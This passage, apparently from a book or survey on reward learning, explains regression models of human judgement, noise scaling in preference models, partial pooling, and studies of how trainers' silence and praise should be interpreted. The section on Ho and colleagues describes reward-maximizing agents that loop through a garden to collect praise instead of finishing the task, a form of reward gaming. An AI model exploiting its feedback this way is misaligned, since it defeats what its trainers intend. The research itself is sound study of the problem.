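Even a model that reaches the ceiling may work quite differently from the person it describes. Psychologists met this problem when they fitted regressions to the judgements of doctors and clinical psychologists. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) described how clinicians get from information to a diagnosis as a "quite complex idiosyncratic process", but one that researchers could study rigorously. The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a regression can reproduce someone's judgements without sharing the structure of their thinking.

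A rater might score each run on either speed or cleanliness, whichever is worse. A fast run that cleans poorly then gets a poor score, and extra speed wouldn't raise it. If the two features are independent and spread evenly over the same range, a weighted sum fits these scores with an R² of 0.75 and gives each feature a weight of one half. A robot using that formula would accept a loss of cleanliness for a larger gain in speed, even though the rater never traded one feature against the other.

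Even when a person really does use a weighted sum, quite different weights can fit their scores nearly as well. Suppose a rater weights three features, all on the same scale, in the ratio 3:2:1. If the features are uncorrelated, the rater's scores correlate at 0.93 with a formula that weights them equally. If each pair of features correlates at 0.5, this rises to 0.98, and the equal-weight formula accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores. Least squares would find the true ratio from noise-free scores, but a little noise is enough to hide a difference that small.

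Psychologists first noticed how little exact weights can matter when predicting outcomes such as diagnoses. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when a formula derived from a clinician's judgements will predict outcomes better than the clinician does. The formula can do better because it leaves out the clinician's random errors.

Such a formula can predict well without capturing the clinician's real policy. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reviews cases in which random weights with the right signs beat both the judges and the formulas modelled on them. *Linear models in decision making* (Dawes and Corrigan, 1974) reports that equal weights did better still, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes their use in deciding which bullet the Denver police should carry. If almost any weights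 with the right signs predict well, a formula's good predictions are only weak evidence for its particular weights.

This objection can be answered, but not with a high R² alone. One good reply is to test the formula on behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. This identifies formulas that have fitted noise, but if the new runs resemble the old ones, the equal-weight formula will pass too.

Researchers can also compare rival models on the same scores. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a classic collection of clinicians' judgements about patients' personality-test profiles. Models that included the scatter of each profile fitted these judgements better than the linear model did. A later paper with the same main title notes that earlier studies had found little nonlinearity, if any. So a linear model is a reasonable place to start, but researchers can test it.

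The most informative approach is to vary the features independently and choose behaviours on which the rival formulas disagree. For the rater who looks only at the worse feature, improving the better one and checking whether the score changes is enough. For the 3:2:1 rater, a run could gain one unit on the first feature and lose one on the third. The true weights then predict a higher score, and equal weights predict no change. A formula that passes such tests probably describes how the person scores, but the tests don't show whether the person wants what the formula rewards.

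### Caring less or choosing more erratically

When a person gives scores, a researcher can estimate their noise level directly from the spread of the errors. Comparisons don't allow this, because the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the weights w by β, so a researcher can estimate only the product βw.

Suppose comparisons give Ana fitted weights of −0.1 per second and −0.5 per spill, and give another rater, Carla, −0.05 and −0.25. Carla may care half as much about both, or she may care just as much and choose twice as erratically. More comparisons of this kind would not show which. But β cancels out of the ratio between the weights, which is five for both raters, so each would accept a spill to save more than five seconds. Researchers can therefore compare people's trade-offs but not the sizes of their weights.

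The missing scale often doesn't matter for an agent that serves only Carla, because halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But it affects inference, because a researcher has to assume some β to decide how much to trust each answer.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) found in simulations that assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose one run is better by 2 units of true reward, but the rater picks the other by mistake. With β set to 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 12%. With β set to 4, the probability is about 1 in 3,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward function. Too low a β just leaves the researcher less certain than necessary.

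Their remedy is calibration. The researcher tells people which reward function to pursue, collects their feedback, and finds the β that makes this feedback most likely. Ghosal and colleagues tried it with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions in a small grid world. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Calibration improved inferences from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

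A person's noise level therefore depends on the task and how they do it. Calibration also assumes that people are as consistent about goals they are given as about their own, and seven participants are too few to test that.

In the same paper, the researchers simulated an extremely short-sighted person, then fitted the standard model with a calibrated β. The model could match the person's behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well with many different reward functions, so the fit couldn't identify the right one.

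Noise can even be useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a rater who never makes mistakes shows which option is better but not by how much. A rater with a β of 1 picks the better of two runs 73% of the time when they differ by 1 unit of reward, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. A researcher could notice that difference within a hundred or so answers. A rater with a β of 10 would make about one mistake in 22,000 when the runs differ by 1 unit, and practically none when they differ by 2.

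In a simulation with 21 raters and 100 questions about restaurants, Barnett and colleagues used an algorithm that chose the most informative rater for each question. It started with steady raters to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered. This worked better than always asking the steadiest rater. But the simulation assumed that the algorithm knew each rater's β in advance and that all the raters shared one reward function. If β were unknown, a mistake rate of 27% could mean either a small difference in reward between the options or a careless rater.

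### Fixing the scale

Methods that estimate reward and noise together need something to fix the scale. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, ask every rater about the same pair of items. If P is how often a rater picks the better one, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (gap in reward)

A rater who picks one option over another 88% of the time gets a value of 2, and one who picks it 73% of the time gets 1. If both see the same gap in reward between the options, the first has twice the β. But if the second rater cares less about that gap, this method will record a difference in taste as carelessness.

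Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make a similar assumption. They fit one reward function for everybody and let β depend on facts about the rater, such as age. They alternate between improving their estimates of the reward and of β, and they derive confidence intervals for the rewards. To separate the reward from β, they fix part of the formula for β in advance. Their β can also be negative, which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour, but someone who sincerely prefers the answers that others dislike would also get a negative β.

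Another approach is to ask a different kind of question. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give every response an average reward r and a standard deviation s. Comparisons can't determine both, since doubling every r and every s leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add two anchor questions, which ask whether a response exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

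s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 40 for "acceptable" and 70 for "good". One rater calls a certain kind of run at least acceptable 84% of the time and good 16% of the time, so z₁ is 1, z₂ is −1, s is 15 and r is 55. Another rater does so 69% and 31% of the time, so s is 30 and r is again 55. The two raters value the run equally, but the second rater's scores are twice as noisy.

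With anchors, Fang and colleagues raised the accuracy of one reward model on a standard benchmark from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on where the anchor labels came from. But the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and s mostly represented disagreement between people. Fang and colleagues did not use anchors to measure one person's noise. If someone did, two people may still mean different things by "good". The anchors would then fix each person's scale relative to that person's own thresholds, and comparing people would still require assuming that the thresholds match.

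### When each person gives only a few scores

A separate regression for each person works poorly when they give only a handful of scores. Using the group's average weights avoids the problem but erases individual differences. Partial pooling, which Raj applied to people's use of the rating scale, is a compromise that takes a weighted average of the two:

pooled weight = λ × (person's own estimate) + (1 − λ) × (group mean)

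λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true weights across people (τ no longer means a threshold), and SE is the standard error of the person's own estimate. That estimate counts more when the true weights vary more across people or when the estimate is more precise.

Suppose raters deduct 10 points per spill on average, and the true deduction varies between raters with a standard deviation of 4. Dana's few scores give an estimate of 20, with a standard error of 6. Then λ = 16/(16 + 36) ≈ 0.31, and the pooled estimate is about 13 points. If Dana gives four times as many scores and the estimate stays at 20, the standard error halves to 3, λ rises to 0.64, and the pooled estimate becomes 16.4.

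The researcher also has to estimate τ, and the spread of the individual estimates overstates it because that spread includes estimation error. If τ is 4 and everyone's standard error is 6, the separately fitted weights will have a variance of about 16 + 36 = 52, or a standard deviation of 7.2. A wide spread of fitted weights, like the one in the Set study, therefore exaggerates how much people differ unless researchers correct for estimation error.

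Partial pooling reduces error on average but increases it for unusual people. If Dana really minds spills twice as much as others, 13 is a worse estimate than 20. The method pulls erratic raters' estimates hardest towards the mean because their standard errors are larger, so an erratic person with rare tastes will look ordinary.

The weights also have to be on a common scale before pooling. Someone who uses only half the slider will have weights half the usual size. Pulling those weights towards the mean would change the person's trade-offs if it moved one weight proportionally more than another.

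## Dog trainers and silence: inferring how a person gives feedback

The methods so far use a score or a choice for every behaviour. But people who train an agent while it acts often give no response, and a regression on scores would have to drop those moments. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, showed that silence can be evidence too, if the agent has or can infer a model of how its trainer gives feedback. Their model separately represents what the trainer wants the agent to do, how often the trainer makes mistakes, and when the trainer stays silent.

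### One task, four strategies

The agent was a cartoon dog in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat came from one of 12 points around the edge, three on each side, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Trainers aimed to teach the dog to run towards the rat, and ended a session when they thought it had learned enough. The dog's choice didn't affect where the next rat appeared. The learning algorithms had no information about which points were on the same side, so they had to learn the correct direction for each of the 12 points separately.

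Loftin's team sorted trainers by whether they responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions, and to more than half of its wrong ones:

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | reward | punishment |
| Reward-focused | reward | silence |
| Punishment-focused | silence | punishment |
| Inactive | silence | silence |

Many dog trainers are reward-focused. They give treats for success and ignore failure, so the dog can take a missing treat as a sign that it got something wrong. A driving instructor who speaks up only when the learner makes a mistake is punishment-focused, and the learner can take silence as approval.

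### What silence means

In the model, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ+ if they judged the action correct, or μ− if they judged it wrong. Otherwise they reward actions they judged correct and punish those they judged wrong. After an action that really was correct, the probabilities are

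P(reward) = (1 − ε)(1 − μ+)

P(punishment) = ε(1 − μ−)

P(silence) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

and after a wrong action they are

P(reward) = ε(1 − μ+)

P(punishment) = (1 − ε)(1 − μ−)

P(silence) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Take a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a correct action and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after a wrong one. Suppose the dog has never seen a rat at this point before, so each of its four actions has a 25% chance of being right. It runs up, and the trainer does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that up was right is now

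(0.25 × 0.18) / (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82) = 0.045 / 0.66 ≈ 7%

With the strategy reversed (μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1), the two probabilities of silence change places, and the same silence raises the chance to 0.205/0.34 ≈ 60%. The same calculation for every strategy and response, still with ε = 0.1 and a starting chance of 25%, gives:

| Strategy (μ+, μ−) | After a reward | After a punishment | After silence |
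|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | 75% | 4% | 25% |
| Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | 75% | 4% | 7% |
| Punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1) | 75% | 4% | 60% |
| Inactive (0.9, 0.9) | 75% | 4% | 25% |

Rewards and punishments mean the same thing under every strategy, because μ+ and μ− cancel out of the comparison between a correct action and a wrong one. Only the meaning of silence depends on the strategy, and silence carries no information when μ+ and μ− are equal.

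The four labels group together trainers who differ in the model. Suppose a trainer punishes every action they judge wrong but rewards only 60% of those they judge correct, so μ+ is 0.4 and μ− is 0. This trainer counts as balanced, yet their silence raises the chance that the action is correct from 25% to 75%, as much as a reward does.

### Learning with and without knowing the strategy

The first of the team's two algorithms, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), needs the values of ε, μ+ and μ− in advance. For each of the 12 points, it stores the probability that each action is right, starting at 25%. When a rat appears, the dog takes the action with the highest probability. SABL then multiplies each action's probability by the chance of the trainer's response if that action were right, and rescales the four results to add up to 1. If the trainer responds more than once to the same action,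 only the last response counts, which lets people correct a mistake.

These updates amount to keeping a running score for each action at each point:

score = A × (rewards − punishments) + B × silences

A is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and B is the logarithm of the probability of silence after a correct action divided by its probability after a wrong one. For the reward-focused trainer above, A is 2.2 and B is −1.5, so three silences slightly outweigh two rewards. B is positive for a punishment-focused trainer and zero for a balanced one with equal μ+ and μ−.

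The second algorithm, inferring SABL or I-SABL, doesn't know μ+ or μ−. If it knew the right answers, it could estimate them from how often the trainer was silent after correct and wrong actions. If it knew μ+ and μ−, it could use silence to find the right answers. I-SABL alternates between the two problems, a method called expectation maximisation:

1. Start with a random guess at the right action for each of the 12 points.
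2. Treat that guess as true, and weight every possible pair of μ+ and μ− by how well it explains all the responses so far. Average B over the pairs using these weights.
3. At each point, choose the action with the highest score under the new B.
4. If any choice has changed, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm repeats this after every action the dog takes. Checking every possible set of answers would mean going through 4¹² sets, or about 17 million.

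Suppose the dog has learned what to do at one point. It got a reward all four times it ran the right way, and silence all three times it ran the wrong way. If all pairs of μ+ and μ− were equally likely beforehand and ε is 0.1, these seven responses suggest a reward-focused trainer. When the dog then tries an action at a new point and the trainer is silent, the chance that the action was right falls from 25% to about 10%, close to the 7% it would be if the dog knew the trainer's strategy.

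This only works once explicit feedback has shown some of the correct actions. If a trainer has been silent ten times in a row, the dog may have made ten mistakes with a reward-focused trainer or ten good choices with a punishment-focused one. Both explanations fit equally well. More silence can't distinguish them, but a reward or punishment can, only because the model assumes that everyone uses rewards for actions they think are correct and that ε is below one half.

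### How much time the algorithms saved

In the first experiment with volunteers, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog. The researchers compared SABL with two algorithms that treat a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, then choose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0. The dog learned all 12 answers in 53% of sessions under SABL, compared with 17% and 19% under the numeric algorithms. SABL also needed significantly fewer steps to reach three quarters of the answers right, and to reach all of them. A rat appeared every two seconds, so fewer steps took less of the trainer's time.

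However, SABL ignored silence in that comparison too, because the researchers had set it to assume a balanced strategy with equal μ+ and μ−. Its lead must have come from something other than interpreting silence. One possible cause is that the numeric algorithms added up all the responses to an action, so a trainer who pressed the wrong key and then the right one cancelled out their own feedback.

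The second experiment did test the use of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. Of 43 people, 26 finished at least one session. I-SABL learned all 12 answers in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, and I-SABL took significantly fewer steps to learn them all. There was no significant difference in how quickly the two got half or three quarters of the answers right. Loftin's team had expected this, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can work out the trainer's strategy.

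SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first experiment to 23% in the second, where many more of the trainers had experience with dogs. In the second experiment, 75% of sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44% in the first. This meant more silence, which SABL ignores. The numeric algorithms would probably have done worse with these trainers too, but the researchers never compared I-SABL with those algorithms using human trainers, so we don't know how much it would help.

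The statistical tests also treat each session as if it came from a different person. But *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the work, reports that 51 people in the first experiment and 18 in the second trained at least two dogs. The p-values are therefore probably too small, although the differences in success rates are large.

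Tests with simulated trainers gave a cleaner measure of how much the strategy matters. The agent moved around a grid and had to work out which of 192 tasks the trainer was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps it needed, with the number of rewards and punishments in brackets.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, correct strategy | SABL, assuming balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 (39) | 47 (41) | 47 (41) |
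| Reward-focused | 69 (54) | 65 (51) | 153 (71) |
| Punishment-focused | 76 (15) | 51 (11) | 191 (37) |

Inferring the trainer's strategy instead of assuming a balanced one saved 55% of the steps with a reward-focused trainer and 60% with a punishment-focused trainer. The punishment-focused trainer also had to give 15 responses instead of 37. When SABL assumed that a reward-focused trainer was punishment-focused, it treated silence after each mistake as approval. When it made the opposite error, it treated silence after each success as criticism. In both cases it failed to find the task in most runs. The savings are a best case because the simulated trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms assumed.

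### Who uses which strategy

Of the volunteers' sessions, 93 were balanced, 125 reward-focused, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. The later article correctly describes these as counts of sessions. The 2014 paper describes them as counts of participants, but they add up to 227 and only 169 people took part.

The researchers recruited many of these volunteers from dog-training forums, including a Facebook group devoted to positive reinforcement. In the first experiment, trainers with more experience with dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The second experiment included only four people without such experience, too few for a useful comparison.

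Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, trained the same dog very differently. Of their 178 sessions, 151 (85%) were balanced and only 25 (14%) were reward-focused. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent got at least half of the answers right. This may have inflated the balanced share, since some agents ignored silence and would have learned little from reward-focused trainers, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

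The researchers also replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow. The share of balanced sessions stayed between 83% and 88%, with no significant differences between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow. People without dog-training experience seemed somewhat more likely to use a reward-focused strategy with the dog than with the robot. Loftin and colleagues suggest that empathy may have made these people reluctant to punish the dog, but call the evidence weak.

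Changing the interface had little clear effect. In versions where the dog cried out when punished, trainers used reward-focused strategies in 17 of 71 sessions (24%), compared with 30 of 230 (13%) in versions without the cry or any other added feedback. That difference is suggestive, but it appears only after pooling two experiments that found no significant difference on their own, and some people contributed several sessions. In versions that displayed the percentage of answers the dog had learned, trainers used reward-focused strategies in 10 of 86 sessions (12%). That doesn't support Loftin and colleagues' claim that the display also made these strategies more likely.

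All these classifications depend on knowing what the trainer wanted. The researchers estimated μ+ and μ− by counting silences after actions that were correct for the task they had set. If a trainer had instead wanted the dog to run away from the rats, their rewards would have counted as errors and their silences as part of a strategy. This risk is small in a game with one obvious aim, but much larger for a household robot whose owner hasn't said what they want.

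### Strategy is not a fixed trait

If each person had one strategy, an agent could learn it once and use it for every later task. Some of the evidence seems to suggest that people do keep the same strategy. Loftin's team split each session of two volunteer experiments in half and found the same strategy in both halves for 85% of sessions in the first experiment and 92% in the second.

But these sessions were short, and each involved a single task. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) had 30 Mechanical Turk workers train a similar dog to walk through a house to a room of a given colour, sometimes pushing a chair or a bag there. In about 81% of the training runs, the trainers were inactive, meaning they responded to very little of what the dog did. With the rats, this strategy had hardly occurred, and the most common strategy on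 Mechanical Turk had been to respond to nearly everything. Peng's team think people ignored good behaviour in the house because the dog often made correct moves without any help.

The mix of strategies also varied with the command and how the dog moved. For the easiest command, 32% of runs were punishment-focused, compared with 6% and 8% for the other two. Of the 30 workers, 26 changed strategy at least once. Some of these changes may only reflect the cut-off at one half, because a run with only two mistakes gives very little evidence about μ−. But many followed a pattern. In 90% of the switches from punishment-focused to inactive, the dog had already learned the command, and the workers seemed to be checking its work.

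A change like this can reverse the meaning of silence within a session. One of Loftin's participants first rewarded successes and tolerated mistakes, then started punishing mistakes once the dog "had learned". Early on, this person's silence meant the dog was probably wrong. If they also stopped rewarding the dog for what it already knew, their silence would later mean it was probably right. I-SABL fits one pair of μ+ and μ− to the whole session, so it would interpret some of these silences backwards. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly found that the score a trainer gives an action can depend on how the agent has been behaving.

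The pace of the task also matters. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had 60 people train a dog that slowed down when it was unsure what to do and sped up when it was confident. People gave more explicit feedback where the dog was unsure. This may have been partly because they had more time to respond. If so, some silences in a fast task mean only that the trainer was too slow.

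An agent's designer could avoid having to infer a person's feedback strategy by telling people how the agent will interpret silence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 26 people who judged recorded games of Pac-Man and were silent about 30% of the time. After two videos without instructions about silence, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. They then trained agents on the judgements. Treating silence as approval worked best for both groups, including the one told that silence would count as criticism.

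An interpretation of silence can improve an agent even if it isn't what the person meant, so the result doesn't show that people naturally mean silence as approval. The recorded games were much better than random play, and an agent that treated every recorded action as good also did better than one that treated every action as bad. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the result.

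### What the model leaves out

SABL has only one level of reward and one of punishment. One participant gave up to five rewards for a single success, but the algorithm used only the last. Loftin's team chose this design because extra rewards might express frustration or a view of the dog's overall progress, rather than a stronger preference for the action. The model also gives no partial credit, so it would count all 12 kinds of failure in the Set study as equally wrong.

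It also assumes that people respond only to the latest action. That is reasonable with the rats, where each run is a separate attempt, but less so for a robot partway through a longer task. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and taking control when they wanted to correct it. The robot's latest action was about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed before they stepped in. So a person who doesn't correct a clumsy movement while the task is going well doesn't necessarily approve of the movement.

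The parameters μ+ and μ− describe how often people stay silent but not why. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, offer a reason for people who supervise robots, which is that stepping in takes effort. In their model,

P(stepping in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the cost of stepping in. Suppose two people both think their own action would be 1 unit better than the robot's. If stepping in costs the first person nothing, they do it 84% of the time. If it costs the second person 2 units, they do it only 16% of the time. An agent that assumed the same cost for both would conclude that the second person minded the mistake less. The model also allows for beliefs, since someone who expects the robot to do well has less reason to step in.

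SABL's most important limit for reward inference is that it learns a target policy, not a reward function. Knowing that a trainer considers one action correct doesn't reveal how much better it is than the others. In the kitchen example, a trainer who approves of a run that saves 20 seconds but causes one spill has shown that they mind a spill less than a 20-second delay. They might mind it as much as a 5-second delay or a 19-second one. In the grid tests, the algorithms did choose among possible goals, but only from a list of 192, and they could tell two goals apart only if the goals called for different actions.

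A later version of the model connects feedback to the size of the difference. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, replace the judgement of correct or wrong with an advantage δ, which is how much better the action is than the average of those available:

P(reward) = (1 − μ+) × [(1 − 2ε) × σ(αδ) + ε]

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A slightly better action gets a reward only a little more often than an average one, while a much better action nearly always gets one unless the trainer is silent or makes an error. So how often a person rewards an action is evidence of how much they value it. But α multiplies δ just as the noise coefficient multiplies the weights in a comparison, so the feedback alone can't determine the scale of the rewards. In this version,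 the researcher also sets μ+ and μ− by hand. If a trainer rewards a good action only half the time out of habit, and the researcher has set μ+ to 0.1, the algorithm will estimate that the action is barely better than average.

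## Praise as a message: why feedback is not itself the reward

The dog in Loftin's experiments treated each reward as a clue to what its trainer wanted. A standard reinforcement learning agent treats rewards as something to collect, so it can learn to run in circles for more praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they reward and punish. Most people gave feedback suited to a learner that treats rewards as clues, and they kept doing so even when the learner was only collecting rewards. A reward function fitted directly to such a person's praise can therefore favour behaviour that the person was trying to prevent.

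### Two ways to learn from a treat

Suppose a toddler gets a sweet for using the toilet. He may conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that his parents gave him the sweet because he did the right thing. Ho and colleagues call the first interpretation *feedback as reinforcement* and the second *feedback as communication*, and they define a learner for each.

The reward maximizer adds up the feedback it expects:

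value of an action = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, f₁ is the feedback for the next action, and so on, assuming the learner keeps choosing the best actions it can. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts.

Much like Loftin's SABL, the signal reader uses Bayes' rule to infer which target policy the teacher has in mind. In the team's experiments, feedback f ranges from −1 to 1 and multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e^(2f). Praise (0.5) multiplies them by 2.7 and a treat (1) by 7.4. A bigger reward is therefore stronger evidence that the action was right, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the person values the action more.

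The two learners behave alike when there is only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, but they can behave differently when one action leads to another.

### A loop through the flower beds

Ho's team used a three-by-three grid of tiles as a yard. A dog starts at the bottom left and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. The other four tiles are garden, which the dog should stay off.

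Imagine an owner who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. The dog can then do this:

| Step | Where it takes the dog | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Up | along the path | +0.5 |
| Up | along the path | +0.5 |
| Right | to the tile beside the house | +0.5 |
| Down | into the garden | −0.5 |
| Down | further through the garden | −0.5 |
| Left | out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 |

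The lap is a positive reward cycle because it earns +1 and puts the dog back where it began. If entering the house earns a treat, going straight there earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points, and then the rewards stop. A dog that does one lap first gets 3.5, and a dog that does ten gets 12.5. With γ at 0.99, circling forever earns a discounted total of about 17 points and going straight home about 2.5, so a reward maximizer never enters the house. The signal reader avoids this problem because it takes the scolding to mean that it should stay out of the garden and the praise to mean that it should follow the path.

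An owner who noticed the problem could reward the dog only for reaching the house. Replacing each scolding with a mild shock (−1) would not be enough, because the lap would then earn zero but a shorter, four-step loop that crosses only one garden tile would still earn 0.5.

### One step each from 24 dogs

In the first experiment, 39 online workers each watched 24 different dogs take a single step, which together covered every possible step in the yard. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider with marks at a mild shock (−1), scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (0.5) and a few treats (1). They had no earlier behaviour from the same dog to compare the step with.

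The six steps of the loop earned +1.20 on average. But points on a slider may not add up the way a rater thinks they would for a dog, so Ho's team also asked which combinations of feedback a dog would accept. Of the 39 workers, 35 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, but only 16 thought the same of one shock and one treat. The team then checked five loops for each person. A loop back and forth along the path counted as a positive reward cycle if the person had rewarded both steps, and a loop through the garden counted if the person's answers implied that the dog would prefer the loop's combined feedback to nothing. By this measure, 36 of the 39 had produced at least one positive reward cycle.

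A purely numerical analysis with γ at 0.99 found cycles for 38 of 39 people, but that test is very sensitive. In the example above, a two-step loop would beat going home if it earned only about 0.05 points per round trip, which a slip of the slider could produce. The average of +1.20 is too large for such a slip to explain.

The labels on the slider made little difference either. In a second version, 40 people used only physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 used only words. Cycles appeared for 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

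These results are strong evidence that people don't design their feedback for a far-sighted reward maximizer, but weaker evidence that they mean it as a message. A trainer might believe that dogs care only about the next reward. Rewarding each good step would then be sensible reinforcement, because such a dog would learn the path. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the experiment, acknowledges that the two learners choose the same actions when they give future feedback no weight. Most workers did think that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, but a dog could do that without being able to plan a lap of the garden.

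### Two kinds of teacher

People differed widely in how they gave feedback, which the average doesn't show. Ho's team described each person by their 22 scores for steps that didn't start from the house, then grouped people with similar scores. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path and punished it for being in the garden, whichever way it was walking. The other eight people fell into smaller groups.

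So one kind of teacher scolded the dog for stepping back along the path, while the other praised it for the same step. Both kinds probably had the same goal. The researchers had told everyone to get the dog into the house, and 11 of the 16 who rewarded places had mentioned the house when describing the task in their own words beforehand. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. They may also have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden and would apply what it learned on one tile to the rest.

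The group sizes depend on the method. With a different measure of similarity, the 2015 report found groups of 17, 17 and 5. It also found only one person who scored the way a teacher of reward maximizers should.

The second group doesn't fit the communication hypothesis well, at least in its simplest form. From the middle tile on the left side, the dog can go up, down or right into the garden. If a person praises going up and scolds the other two moves, the signal reader assigns a 79% probability to up being correct. If a person praises both up and down, it assigns 47% to each and can't determine which way the house is. Reading praise as a message helps only if the learner also has the right model of what this person means by it.

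### Whether people change their approach

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight game days. The dog's improvement was scripted, but everyone believed it was responding to them. It behaved perfectly on days 6 and 7, then walked the loop on day 8. According to the 2015 report, people still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

Another 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days in a row before walking the loop. This time the net reward for the lap was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Ho and colleagues count this as further evidence that people use feedback to communicate, because people still rewarded correct steps and other loops may still have given a net positive reward. But people's rewards had shrunk enough that the main loop might no longer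 have done so, which makes this the weakest part of the case.

In the third set of experiments, real learning algorithms controlled the dog. There were three versions, and in each, 180 people each taught one of six learners. Four of the learners were reward maximizers and two were signal readers. In one version the dog took a random action 20% of the time, and in another it never did. The third version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. A day lasted at most ten steps, just enough for one lap of the loop and the walk home.

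People taught all the learners to stay mostly on the path, but were much better at getting the signal readers to finish the task. The reward maximizers tended to stay outside collecting praise, and those that could plan ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error. So the better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the harder it was for people to train.

Simulated teachers eventually taught all six learners, including the reward maximizers, by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing walking backwards or into the garden. But the human teachers didn't give the reward maximizers smaller rewards for correct steps along the way. In the first version, they gave slightly more to the maximizers that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit them.

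This is better evidence against the idea that people thought dogs were short-sighted, because these teachers could watch the dog turn back for more praise. Still, the teachers had only ten short days and no explanation of how the dog learned. The researchers tested only whether people cut the rewards for correct steps, so some may have tried harsher punishments instead, though if they did, it usually wasn't enough.

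### TAMER: predict the score, then take the best action

An agent can use live feedback without creating loops if it doesn't add the feedback up over time. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the TAMER agent learns to predict the score a person would give each action in the current situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without considering what feedback might come afterwards. When it is beside the house, it predicts a treat for going in and a scolding for going down into the garden, so it goes in.

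Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because an attentive person considers an action's long-term effects before scoring it. The agent then only has to learn the person's scores, which is an ordinary prediction problem. When actions come too fast for a separate response to each, TAMER spreads the score over recent actions from the last fraction of a second, according to how long people take to react. It ignores moments without feedback, since the person may have stopped paying attention.

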